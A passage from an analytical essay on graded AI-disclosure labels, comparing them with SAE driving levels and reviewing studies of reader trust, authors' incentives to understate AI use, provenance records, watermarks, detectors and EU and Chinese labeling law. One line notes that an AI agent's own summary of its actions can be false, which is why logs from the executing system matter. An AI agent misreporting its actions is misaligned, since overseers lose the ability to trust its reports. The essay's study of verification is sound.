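Canellas and Haga compare the Level 2 driver to someone on a two-person assignment whose teammate has the only instructions. The teammate may stop without notice, and the other person must then finish the work at once. If the team fails, it is entirely that person's fault. Canellas and Haga argue that Level 2 puts drivers in this position because it automates whatever engineers can automate and leaves drivers the rest. The rest is mostly monitoring, and researchers have known since the 1950s that people can't keep that up for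 long. They conclude that the resulting crashes were foreseeable, and a designer may be legally liable for failing to prevent a foreseeable accident.

SAE responds that J3016 classifies features and "imposes no requirements". Nothing in it stops a carmaker from adding a camera that watches the driver's eyes, and abolishing the level numbers wouldn't make it any easier for drivers to monitor the car. This defends the standard but does less to help drivers. Someone who understands Level 2 perfectly may still be unable to supervise the car as it requires, so better public understanding would prevent only some of the crashes.

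Brad Templeton, a consultant who worked on Google's early self-driving cars, thinks it is backwards to define a self-driving car by the human's role. In Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018), he compares this to defining the first automobiles by what the horse did. He also objects that numbering the levels suggests a progression, even though a driverless shuttle that would count as Level 4 was on sale before Tesla's Level 2 Autopilot. Partly at his urging, SAE added a statement that the numbers aren't an order, but he considers that too little.

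Templeton would separate driver assistance from self-driving cars completely and sort the self-driving ones by where they can go, such as highways or slow city streets. He fears that people will otherwise take the deaths of Tesla drivers as evidence against driverless taxis, which work differently. His scheme would help passengers and city councils more than drivers, because he treats a driver using assistance as "always present and alert", and the owners in the IIHS survey often weren't.

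Koopman, by contrast, wants more emphasis on the human's role. In 2021 he proposed five modes for describing vehicles to the public. In *Assistive* mode the person drives with help from the car. In *Supervised* mode the car drives while she watches. In *Automated* mode she can ignore the road but still has to make sure the children are buckled in. In *Autonomous* mode the car needs no one, and *Road Testing* mode is for trained safety drivers. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers, uses even plainer categories, based on whether the driver's eyes must be on the road, whether her hands must be on the wheel, and whether there is a driver.

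These schemes are easier to understand than six numbers, but they disagree about Level 3.

| Scheme | Categories | Where a Level 3 feature goes |
|---|---|---|
| SAE's own grouping | Driver support, automated driving | Automated driving |
| Templeton | Driver assistance, self-driving cars | Neither, because he considers it a passing phase |
| Koopman | Assistive, Supervised, Automated, Autonomous, Road Testing | Supervised |
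| Mobileye | Eyes on or off, hands on or off, no driver | Eyes off, hands off |

Koopman puts Level 3 under Supervised because he reads J3016 as making the user responsible for noticing problems even without a warning. That reading seems too strict, since the committee limits this duty to obvious problems. But he is right that companies mean different things by "Level 3". A plain label like "Supervised" doesn't settle who is responsible when the experts haven't agreed.

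### What lawmakers have taken from the levels

The levels have worked better for the readers they were written for than for the public. Even critics rely on J3016's vocabulary. Koopman, for example, uses "Level 2" and "Level 3" to say what he wants governments to regulate.

That vocabulary has spread far enough to be used in describing China's draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to the national legislature for a first reading on August 25, 2026. *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026) describes the draft as moving toward SAE's classification by shifting liability to the carmaker while Level 3 functions are active. The draft's chapter on autonomous vehicles doesn't mention any level number in Newly Possible's English translation, *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*. It distinguishes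 automated-driving vehicles, which continuously perform "all dynamic driving tasks" under their design operating conditions, from vehicles with driver-assistance functions, which help with only part of those tasks.

The terms come from the same vocabulary as J3016, and the dividing line falls between Levels 2 and 3. If a vehicle breaks a traffic rule while its automated-driving function is on, the manufacturer or importer has to deal with the violation. A company that says the function was unrelated to the violation has to prove it. The ordinary rules for drivers apply when the function is off or the car has only driver assistance. For now, those rules will cover most Chinese drivers. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) puts the penetration rate of Level 2 among passenger vehicles at 70.5%, while the first Level 3 cars have only begun operating in designated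 areas.

The provisions would shift only some kinds of liability. Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised on them, says in Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* that they don't fully address civil compensation, product liability or criminal liability. They also leave open who is responsible during a handover between the system and the driver, which is when a clear answer matters most at Level 3.

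Britain is also giving the public a two-way distinction, but through advertising rules. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects certain marketing terms, which CCAV's *Automated vehicles* (2025) says will help prevent misunderstanding. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) reports that from January 7, 2027, companies may not use eight such terms to promote a vehicle the government hasn't authorized as self-driving. The IIHS's results on system names suggest that these restrictions could help more than teaching people the level numbers.

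China's regulators use the numbers in their technical rules, but not always as J3016 defines them. In August 2026 the industry ministry introduced mandatory safety standards for Levels 3 and 4. Asia Business Daily reports that the draft required a Level 3 car to stop safely by itself if the driver fails to respond. J3016 doesn't require that, so a buyer who looked up SAE's definition would underestimate what such a car must be able to do.

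The Chinese standard requires manufacturers to tell users not only the automation level but also the system's operating boundaries, its limitations and the user's responsibilities, according to *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026). This information must appear in the manual, on websites and on displays inside the car.

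## How readers and authors respond to graded disclosure

A driver who misunderstands a car's automation level may stop watching the road, while a reader who misunderstands an AI label may only misjudge a text or its author. But authors can foresee that judgment, and it affects what they are willing to disclose. Whether AI labels work therefore depends both on whether readers understand the grades and on how much an honest answer hurts the author.

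### What people want disclosed

In hypothetical cases, Fang and colleagues found that people who took the reader's perspective called for disclosure more often than people who took the writer's. They report that the odds of saying yes (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) were 79.7% lower among those who took the writer's perspective.

That figure applies only when the writer couldn't have done the work without AI, made little effort and let the AI lead, but copied little of its text. If the writer instead steers the AI toward a definite goal, the study's coefficients imply that readers and writers are almost equally likely to say yes. Steering cut readers' odds of saying yes by about 71% and raised writers' by about 36%. The two sides therefore disagree most about work in which the AI led. Xexéo's Control facet would record who led, but the short code he recommends for everyday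 use omits it.

Copying the AI's text directly multiplied readers' odds by about 2.6, and a writer's ability to manage without AI roughly halved them. The text's purpose, whether to help readers evaluate the writer, to teach them or to entertain them, made no clear difference.

Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer science researchers to rate 21 tasks from 1 (no need to disclose AI use) to 5 (always disclose it). The average rating was 2.95, and the table gives some of the ratings.

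| Task done with AI | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data sets | 4.02 |
| Proposing new hypotheses | 3.54 |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 |
| Creating or changing figures | 3.00 |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 |
| Finding relevant literature | 2.46 |

The researchers also rated each task for different degrees of human involvement. Ratings fell by 0.44 on average when a person did most of the work and checked the AI closely, and rose by 0.49 when the AI did most of it under loose supervision. These extremes differ by less than a point, while the tasks in the table differ by more than a point and a half. A label that gave the AI's share of the work without naming the task would therefore omit the factor that affected ratings more. However, opinions varied widely, and people who answer a survey about disclosure probably care about it more than most.

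Most respondents wanted a disclosure of a few sentences or a short paragraph. In it, 71% expected the authors to take responsibility for the work and 62% expected an account of human oversight, but fewer than half wanted the name of the AI model. A single-digit level could not convey any of this information.

Mohapatra and Pruthi then compared these wishes with 13,867 disclosure statements from two AI conferences. Language editing, which respondents thought rarely needed disclosure, appeared in 96.5% of the statements at one conference and 81.4% at the other, while synthetic data appeared in about 2% at each. The difference may only mean that researchers use AI more often for editing. But 95 submissions used the same statement, word for word, that AI had polished the language and had no part in the ideas or methods. This copying is harder to excuse, though the statement may have been true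 of some of those papers, and a grade would be even easier to copy.

News readers ask for detail too. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, had 40 people read short articles with no AI notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Six people missed or skipped the notice in at least one session, although the researchers had told them to read it. Of the other 34 people, 22 preferred the detailed notice and 11 the one-line notice. Eight of those 11 proposed a short notice that opens to show more, but Meta's figures on label clicks suggest that few people would open it.

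### "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated"

Readers can distinguish partial AI help from full generation when the wording makes the difference plain. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* summarizes an experiment in which 415 participants found messages labeled "AI-generated" less credible than those labeled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". The label didn't change how credible they found the source.

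One reason may be that people take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* describes two experiments at the University of Zurich with nearly 2,000 participants. Participants found headlines with the label less credible, whether or not they were true, and even when a person had written them. They assumed that AI had written the entire article. Meta's photographers had complained about much the same misunderstanding.

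Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, tested three grades of AI involvement on 69 people, most of whom had written or reviewed machine learning papers. The participants read research abstracts that a person had written, that an AI had edited, or that an AI had generated from the paper. About half learned which kind they were reading, and the rest had to guess. The table shows the participants' average trust in each kind, on a scale from −2 to 2.

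| Abstract | Readers who knew the kind | Readers who had to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Written by a person, edited by AI | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Generated by AI | 0.54 | 0.51 |

With labels, the edited abstracts ranked first and the generated ones last. Without labels the order was reversed, although none of those three averages differed clearly from neutral. Readers who guessed the kind of abstract were right in 35 of 98 attempts, about as often as chance would predict, so the labels gave readers information they couldn't get from the text. The sample is small, and the gaps between the labeled averages may be due to chance, but these readers didn't treat every mention of AI as a reason for distrust.

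Other experiments give less reason to expect that a precise label will remove the penalty. In *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) tested notices that named the task AI had performed for a news story. Every notice made the story seem less trustworthy to the 683 participants, though by different amounts. An earlier version of the paper reports that the effect depended on readers' politics, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. However, *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, reports no significant loss of credibility from a byline that credited AI alone or AI and a person together.

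These experiments all use plain words and at most a few steps. Nobody seems to have shown readers a bare "Level 3" or "A3" and asked what the person and the AI had each done, which is roughly how Seppelt and colleagues tested the driving definitions. The nearest evidence is readers' ratings of how helpful labels were. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which people rated labels that identified an image as AI-generated as more helpful for understanding how it was made than labels such as "False" or "Misleading". The differences were moderate, at 0.38 to 0.65 standard deviations. But people can find a label helpful and still misunderstand it, as drivers do with the name "Autopilot".

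### How much trust disclosure costs

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, came closest to testing a full scale. They had 261 people in Japan read texts such as an apology, a diary entry and a news report, and rate the author of each. They then told the readers that AI had generated or edited a certain share of the text, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and asked them to rate the author again. AI had in fact written all the texts, apart from small corrections, so only the stated share differed.

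The higher the stated AI share, the more readers lowered their ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. The share, the kind of text and the readers' knowledge of AI together explained only about a fifth of the variation in these changes. Trust and likability fell most for personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in the hospital. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology that was supposedly 10% AI. In other cases, readers often accepted a small share as ordinary assistance. Of the 183 comments that described the AI's role as appropriate or merely supportive, 68% were about texts with a stated share below 50%.

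Part of this penalty may come from readers learning about the AI after they had formed an opinion of the author, which may have made them feel the author had hidden it. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* also tested late disclosure and found that it significantly reduced credibility, while a byline at the start did not. Nakano and colleagues fitted a straight line to the shares, so their model can't show whether trust falls steadily or drops sharply at some point. Knowing this would help in deciding where to divide one level from the next.

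In Prajod and colleagues' experiment, the length of the notice had at least as much effect as the amount of AI use. The table shows how many readers would have subscribed to the fictional outlet.

| Notice | Articles with light AI editing | Articles largely generated by AI |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 50% | 38% |
| Detailed | 33% | 22% |

With no notice, 50% would have subscribed. The difference between light and heavy AI use was two people in each row, and only the 22% rate differed significantly from the rate with no notice. Average trust in the articles barely changed. It was 10.3 out of 15 with no notice, 10.4 with the one-line notice and 9.9 with the detailed one, and only lifestyle articles showed a clear drop.

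The detailed notices promised human review and gave an address for reporting errors, which should have reassured readers. Perhaps several sentences about AI made its use harder to forget. Everyone also read the articles without notices first, so fatigue or practice could explain some of the change. Still, most of these readers preferred the kind of notice that made them trust the outlet less. That may be reasonable, since someone who learns that AI wrote most of an article may have good reason to trust it less.

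Several larger studies found little or no penalty. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of AI in news, only ten of which dealt with disclosure. Five of those had usable results on credibility, and none found a purely negative effect. Two found no effect, two found mixed effects, and one found a positive effect. Skepticism seemed more likely when a notice implied full automation and didn't mention human oversight.

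*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-generated arguments about public policy. Some saw a label saying the author was an AI, some saw one saying it was a human expert, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, willingness to share the messages, or how accurate people judged them to be. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a probability sample of British adults, found that labels reduced perceived accuracy but had few wider effects.

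The findings differ partly because people were judging different things. Akpinar and colleagues summarize research by Rae in which an AI label left trust in the text's quality unchanged but made its creator seem less qualified and less hardworking. They also describe 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organizations that disclosed AI use consistently lost trust. For an author deciding what to disclose, readers' opinion of the author is probably what matters.

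### Works without a label

If disclosure lowers trust, an unlabeled work may get more trust than it deserves. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports no general penalty for unlabeled AI-altered posts. It also warns that AI can make a post seem more credible by adding new, unchecked material, because readers can't tell where the material came from.

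When Nakano and colleagues told readers that a text was 0% AI, many praised the author's skill and sincerity, and one called the author "very intelligent, capable, and sincere", although AI had written that text too. The lowest grade on a scale can therefore raise readers' opinion of an author, even when the grade is false, much as a "handmade" label raises buyers' opinion of a product.

But leaving out a label doesn't always help. In Akpinar and colleagues' study, readers trusted human-written abstracts about half as much when they had to guess the source (0.38) as when they were told it (0.78). They suspected some AI involvement in all three kinds of abstract. When readers are this suspicious, a believable label helps an honest author. These readers knew AI unusually well and the researchers had asked them to look for it, so the same may not yet be true of people scrolling through a newsfeed.

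Labels can also distort how people judge whether a claim is true. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people science texts with and without an AI label. The label made true information seem less credible and false claims more credible, according to a press release, *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026). People who get used to AI labels may also become less wary of misleading photographs that don't have one. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out that an earlier experiment on image labels couldn't have detected this effect, because all its images were both AI-generated and misleading.

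### Whether two raters would choose the same level

A grade means little if it depends on who assigns it. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether two people rating the same work would choose the same level on the REAL Rating, the Rhode Island scale or any other scale for AI-assisted works. The closest result comes from a study of agents, in which Cihon and colleagues' three raters agreed poorly about which actions the software allowed. Mohapatra and Pruthi had three researchers label 100 disclosure statements to check an AI model's labels, and the two sets mostly matched. This shows that people can read a disclosure statement consistently, but not that two people would write the same statement about the same work.

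A proper test would start with a few hundred works in different media, each with a complete log of its prompts, drafts and edits. Several raters would study each log and choose a level without consulting one another, and the author would choose one too. Researchers would then calculate how far the agreement exceeded what luck would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

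Suppose two raters each put 80% of the works at Level 1 and 20% at Level 2. They would agree on 68% of the works by luck (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agreed on 75%, kappa would be only about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck. The researchers should also report each level separately, because high agreement about untouched and fully generated works could hide confusion about the levels in between. Drivers in Seppelt and colleagues' survey showed that pattern.

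A second round should omit the logs, since most authors don't keep any. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment by Zindulka and others in which people generated ideas and wrote alone, with AI, or with a mixture of the two. A week later, many couldn't correctly remember which ideas and sentences had been theirs, and the mixed work caused the most errors. An author may therefore report the wrong level even if the definitions are clear and she tries to be honest.

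### A form that asks about each activity

Ahmetoglu and colleagues built a web form called DAISY to help authors report their AI use more fully. It lists six activities, including brainstorming, coding, drafting and language editing. For each one, the author chooses none, low, medium or high AI support and can add a note. The form also has fields for the tools, the data shared with them and the human review. It then produces a statement that the author can edit. Unlike most proposals for structured disclosure, DAISY has been tested with users.

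In the trial, 31 academics each chose a paper they had helped to write. They first wrote a disclosure statement without help and then used DAISY. The researchers checked every statement for six elements that publishers ask for.

| Element | Written without help | Generated by DAISY | After the author's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the AI use | 77% | 84% | 77% |
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% | 77% |
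| Version of the tool | 19% | 42% | 42% |
| Where in the paper | 16% | 81% | 74% |
| Extent of the AI use | 13% | 74% | 71% |
| Authors' responsibility | 16% | 81% | 77% |

On average, the statements included 1.90 of the six elements at first, 4.42 with DAISY, and 4.19 after editing. The first figure is surprisingly low because the academics had just read a definition that listed nearly all of these elements. One of them at first disclosed only grammar edits with ChatGPT. With the form, the author also reported that AI had drafted or rewritten some text and had produced or revised several figures and tables. These additions could move the paper from A1 to A3 on the Rhode Island scale.

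Ahmetoglu and colleagues wondered whether fuller statements would make authors uneasy. They asked the academics to rate, from 0 to 10, how comfortable they would be using each statement in a real manuscript. The average was 6.68 for the academics' own statements, 7.16 for DAISY's and 8.00 for the edited version. The differences weren't statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that more detail did not reduce comfort. Fifteen academics preferred the edited statement, nine their own and seven DAISY's. Some preferred their own wording because it better conveyed how limited their AI use had been.

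The trial has limits that Ahmetoglu and colleagues mostly acknowledge. A form that asks about six things will produce statements that mention them. Everyone used DAISY second, after a first attempt that may have helped them remember more, and one researcher did most of the scoring. Nobody compared the statements with records of what the AI had done, so the results show that the statements became more complete but not that they became more accurate. The trial also didn't test whether two co-authors would both choose "medium" for the same paper. And the academics weren't submitting anything, so an embarrassing answer had no consequences.

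### The temptation to report a lower grade

Real authors face consequences for what they disclose. Suppose a consultant had AI write about half of a report. Based on Nakano and colleagues' results, readers will probably think less of her if she says 50% than if she says 20%. They can't tell the difference from the text, and neither could the machine learning experts in Akpinar and colleagues' study. The grade is supposed to help readers judge her work, but their likely reaction gives her a reason to understate AI's share.

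An author who understates her grade risks being found out. If an honest grade lowers readers' trust by two points, an understated one by one point, and exposure by six, then understating saves her one point when it works and loses her four more than honesty when it fails. With these made-up numbers, honesty is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is more than one in five. The experiments do suggest that exposure badly damages trust. Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested public health messages on 1,500 people and found that disclosing AI use at the start made the message less credible but protected the credibility of the institution behind it. People also remembered 17% less of the information when AI use was disclosed.

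A scale also makes small lies easier than a yes-or-no label does, because an author can admit to using AI but understate how much. On a six-level scale, she can report a 2 instead of a 3, perhaps without feeling that she has lied, especially if the boundary depends on a word like "substantial". Fang and colleagues suggest that writers may give themselves too much credit for what AI helped them produce. Two of Prajod and colleagues' participants worried that news outlets would use disclosure to "whitewash" their AI use, by seeming open about it while misstating its extent.

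The best argument for graded disclosure is that many authors now disclose nothing. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite a review in which about 2.5% of articles in medical education journals had an AI statement, and a survey in which 81% of researchers had used AI in their work. If someone who used AI for light editing expects readers to assume that it wrote everything, she will be tempted to say nothing. A label that says "edited" does her less harm than one that says "generated", and in Akpinar and colleagues' study it may have done none. The DAISY trial also suggests that many authors leave things out because they don't know what counts. One participant thought no disclosure was necessary until the form prompted them to consider translation tools and advanced grammar checkers.

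These benefits go mainly to people who used AI lightly. A yes-or-no label groups heavy users with people who only had AI fix a few commas, so it hides how much AI the heavy users relied on. A graded label asks them to reveal this, which gives them more to lose by answering honestly. Adding grades will therefore probably lead light users to report more honestly and heavy users, whose work readers most want to know about, to understate their use more. No experiment has tested this by giving some authors a yes-or-no form and others a graded one, then comparing their answers with logs of their AI use.

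## Who assigns the level and how it can be checked

Heavy users of AI have the most to gain from a false grade. The case for graded labels therefore assumes, as its fifth premise, that whoever assigns the grade is honest or that someone else can check it. Carmakers also have reasons to misstate a level, but a carmaker assigns one level to a feature it designed, and that level covers every car with the feature. A single investigation into whether the level is correct can therefore resolve the question for a hundred thousand owners. Regulators can press for a recall, and an injured person's lawyers can demand the design documents. This outside pressure is more important because no complete test of a driving level exists.

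A label covers only one article, so each article has to be checked separately. If a checker needs an hour to review the prompts and drafts behind one article, a thousand articles will take about half a working year.

### Who knows what, and who gains

| What gets the level | Who sets it | What they know | What a false level can gain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving feature | Manufacturer | The design and the test results | Sales if the level is too high, less responsibility if it is too low |
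| Text | Author | How she made it, as far as she remembers | Readers' trust, if she understates AI's part |
| Agent's action | Developer | When the agent has to ask | Sales, if it overstates the agent's autonomy |
| Agent's action | Company that deploys the agent | Its tools, accounts and default settings | Lower apparent risk, if it overstates human supervision |
| Agent's action | User | What she allowed and whether she looked | Less blame, if she overstates how much the agent did alone |

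An author usually knows more about her text than anyone else, but she may not be the one who labels it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that a company using an AI system has to do the labeling, not the journalists or designers who work under its instructions, even if freelancers operate the system on its behalf. A magazine can therefore be responsible for a label whose accuracy depends on what a freelancer admits to her editor, and she may fear losing her next assignment.

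A vendor selling an AI agent gains by saying that it runs the accounts department by itself, but if the agent then pays a fake invoice, the vendor gains by saying that a person was supposed to approve every payment. A public level, fixed before anything goes wrong, would make it harder to make both claims. This is a good argument for having developers assign levels, even ones that nobody can measure. Under the certificates that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose, an outside body would also test the agent first, though it couldn't know what each customer later allows the agent to do.

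Publishers, like vendors, can have a motive to overstate automation. *The Economist* made its GPT-2 interview sound more automated than it was, and some of the "agents" on Moltbook were people. Checking only for hidden AI would miss both cases.

### Signed provenance records

A consultant might have AI write half of a report and then label it Level 2 on the REAL scale, which means AI only helped with ideas, outlines or summaries. Several kinds of records might show that the label is false.

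One is a signed provenance record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the best-known standard for these, and the records go by the name Content Credentials. In outline, they work like this:

1. A program creates or edits a file and writes down what it did and when.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the file, a short string that will no longer match if anyone changes the file.
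3. It signs the statement and the fingerprint with a secret key. A certificate shows whose key it is.
4. The next program that supports the standard adds a signed entry of its own.
5. Anyone can later recompute the fingerprint and check the signatures.

An entry can also include the work's source type, from a list maintained by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means a generative model made the work, and another type covers works that combine generated material with other material. The types don't indicate how much of a work was generated, so a photograph with one generated cloud and a photograph with a generated crowd could both have the combined type.

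The record shows which company vouches for the statement and that nobody has altered the file since, but not whether the statement is true or what happened in programs that don't support the standard. Taking a screenshot of a picture creates a new file without the record, so a missing record proves very little.

The consultant can get around this even more easily. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to the European rules, explains that PDF, Word and HTML files can carry such data, but loose text in a chat window can't. If she copies the chatbot's paragraphs into her word processor and saves a PDF, the file's record may correctly list a word processor as the software that made it.

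### Tags, drafts and logs

Publishers could also disclose their AI use in a web page's HTML, using the proposed "ai-disclosure" attribute, which browsers and search engines could read. HTML attributes apply to parts of a page, so a single generated paragraph in a ten-paragraph report could have its own label. But the attribute has no signature, and a publisher can enter whatever it likes. The attribute doesn't make a claim more likely to be true, though it does make the claim easier to find and to quote back to the publisher later.

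Saved drafts and prompts come closer to evidence. A document's version history might show that 900 words were pasted in at once at 10:42, and the chat history might show where they came from. Together they could also show what no inspection of the finished text could, such as that the author wrote it herself from a chatbot's outline. But she chooses what to hand over. She can leave out her chats with a second chatbot, or read its answer on her phone and type it in.

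Drafts can also reveal a confidential source or a client's secrets. *Being clear about AI-generated content* (National AI Centre, 2025), an Australian government guide, advises businesses to generally obscure personal details in a file's metadata, such as the author's name, the creation date or the IP address, although an investigator would want these details.

The journal or client could audit a random sample instead of everyone. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, an author did better by being honest only if a false grade had more than a 20% chance of being exposed. If an auditor who sees the drafts catches half of the false grades, auditing a quarter of all papers gives each false grade only a 12.5% chance of exposure. The journal would have to audit more than 40% of papers. It could audit fewer if the penalty for exposure were harsher, such as a public retraction.

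Logs are more useful for agents, because an agent's actions pass through software that can record them as they happen. A good log would show each action, the rule that permitted it, and whether a person approved it. It should come from the computer that carried out the action, because an agent's own summary can be false. Even a perfect log can't show whether the person who clicked "approve" had read the request. The company that runs the agent usually keeps the log, so an outsider with a complaint needs some assurance that the company hasn't edited it, which regular copies to a third party would help provide.

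### Watermarks and detectors

Without records, a checker has only the text. One option is to look for a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that the AI system adds and a matching program can detect.

The EU's voluntary code of practice relies only on watermarks for loose text because such text can't carry metadata. For images, audio, video and files such as PDFs, signatories have to use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. According to Orrick, signatories have to watermark any loose text above 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), even though the watermark may be less reliable there. Watermarking shorter text isn't feasible with current methods, and the code doesn't require it. Signatories may restrict detection tools for loose text to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, until the tools become more reliable.

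A watermark shows that a particular system probably generated the words, but not who supplied the argument or whether anyone checked it. Text also can't be checked this way if the system never added a watermark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) apply the marking duty to finished AI systems, including open-source ones, but only encourage the makers of the underlying models to build marking in. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home may therefore get unmarked text.

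For now, a checker may also have to try one company's detection tool after another. The code's signatories have until February 2, 2027 to provide a way for their tools to work together.

Other detectors look for signs of AI in the style of a text, so they don't need a watermark. The chance that a flagged author is innocent depends on how common AI writing is as well as on the detector. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector flags 90 AI essays and 18 human ones, so one in six flags is wrong. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000, it flags 18 AI essays and about 20 human ones, so more than half of the flags are wrong.

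A graded label is even harder to check. A detector's score of 60% may be the estimated probability that AI wrote the text, not the share of the text that AI wrote. A detector that looks only at wording cannot distinguish an essay written without AI (Level 0 on the REAL scale) from one that a person wrote themselves from an AI outline (Level 2). A detector might raise suspicions about the consultant's report, because AI wrote whole passages of it, but it would be a poor basis for deciding between Level 3 and Level 4.

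### What European law requires

Laws could make up for weak checks by punishing false grades, but they would first have to require grades. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has the widest reach. It requires companies that supply AI systems (providers) to make the output detectable by machine. People and organizations that use the systems professionally (deployers) must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated or AI-altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

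The duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for failing to do so at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

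凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a report by a Chinese news site, says that common EU technical standards for marking and detecting AI content were still being prepared when the grace period ended. It also reports that Poland's AI office, which opened on October 28, was the first national enforcement body of its kind in the EU. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct violations and fine them.

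Under the law, whether text needs a visible label depends on who checked the text. A news article written entirely by AI needs no label if a competent person examined its substance and a named person or company takes legal responsibility for publishing it. An article that AI partly rewrote does need one if nobody reviewed it. A scale based on AI's share of the wording would instead treat the first article as needing disclosure more than the second. The law resembles J3016 here, because J3016's levels also depend on what the person still has to do.

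The exception gives publishers a new reason to exaggerate their human review, because claiming one spares them a label that may reduce readers' trust. The Commission's guidelines are meant to limit this. Orrick reports that they require at least fact-checking, and that a spelling check or an automated review isn't enough. The publisher has to make public who is responsible and how to reach them. If AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exception can lapse. A regulator can ask to see a publisher's review procedures, which is easier than working out what share of the words came from a model.

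Providers don't have to mark output when the system only does standard editing, such as correcting grammar or removing red eyes from a photograph. Summaries count as generated, and so does a paraphrase that changes the meaning, structure and style. But in Orrick's account, converting a photograph to black and white appears among both the exempt and the non-exempt changes, and the guidelines give no way to decide. Any graded scale that separates "edited" from "generated" will have such borderline cases.

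### The icons and the agents

The code offers deployers three optional icons:

- **"AI generated"** is for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control, apart from the prompt.
- **"AI modified"** is for existing human-made content that AI then partly changed.
- **"AI"** alone is for any involvement, or for use with a custom label.

The first two come close to grades, but they leave a wide gap. If an editor asks a chatbot for an article, rewrites a third of it and doesn't check the facts, the article isn't "AI generated", because it has human-created elements. It isn't "AI modified" either, because it didn't start as a human-made article. The editor would have to use the plain "AI" icon, which gives readers no more information than Meta's label. In user tests in several EU countries, the icons with a word beside them were significantly clearer. An interactive second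 layer with provenance details is planned, though readers would presumably have to open it.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, an AI agent that books a room or negotiates a contract with a person has to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will deal with people, it has to design the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. The agent also has to identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorization.

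Agents don't have to disclose their level of autonomy, or whether anyone approved a particular message. A hotel in Lisbon that gets an email from the traveler's agent would learn her name but not whether she was an approver or an observer.

### China and Australia

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on September 1, 2025. They require two kinds of label, one that people can see or hear and one in the file's metadata. The metadata label gives details such as the service provider's name and an ID for the content, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) reports that users who publish AI content online must declare it themselves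 and use the platform's labeling tools.

OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes how platforms then sort posts into three categories. A post is confirmed AI content if its metadata identifies it as AI-generated. It is possible AI content if the metadata is missing but the user has declared it. It is suspected AI content if there is no metadata or declaration but the platform finds signs of AI.

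These categories sort content by the evidence of AI use, not by how much AI did. A retouched portrait with metadata is "confirmed", while a wholly generated video stripped of its metadata is at most "suspected". Most graded scales show how much AI did but not the evidence for it, so a "Level 2" that the author vouches for looks the same as one that an auditor has confirmed from the drafts. (Xexéo's Traceability facet is an exception.) A few words on the label, such as "by the author's own account", would show the difference.

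Cost also limits what an investigator can prove with China's hidden labels. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* summarizes an official's explanation that the metadata keeps only the most recent platform that distributed the content. An investigator therefore can't use it to trace a video through every site that carried it. The official also says that detection isn't mandatory and that the system combines users' declarations with platforms' own identification.

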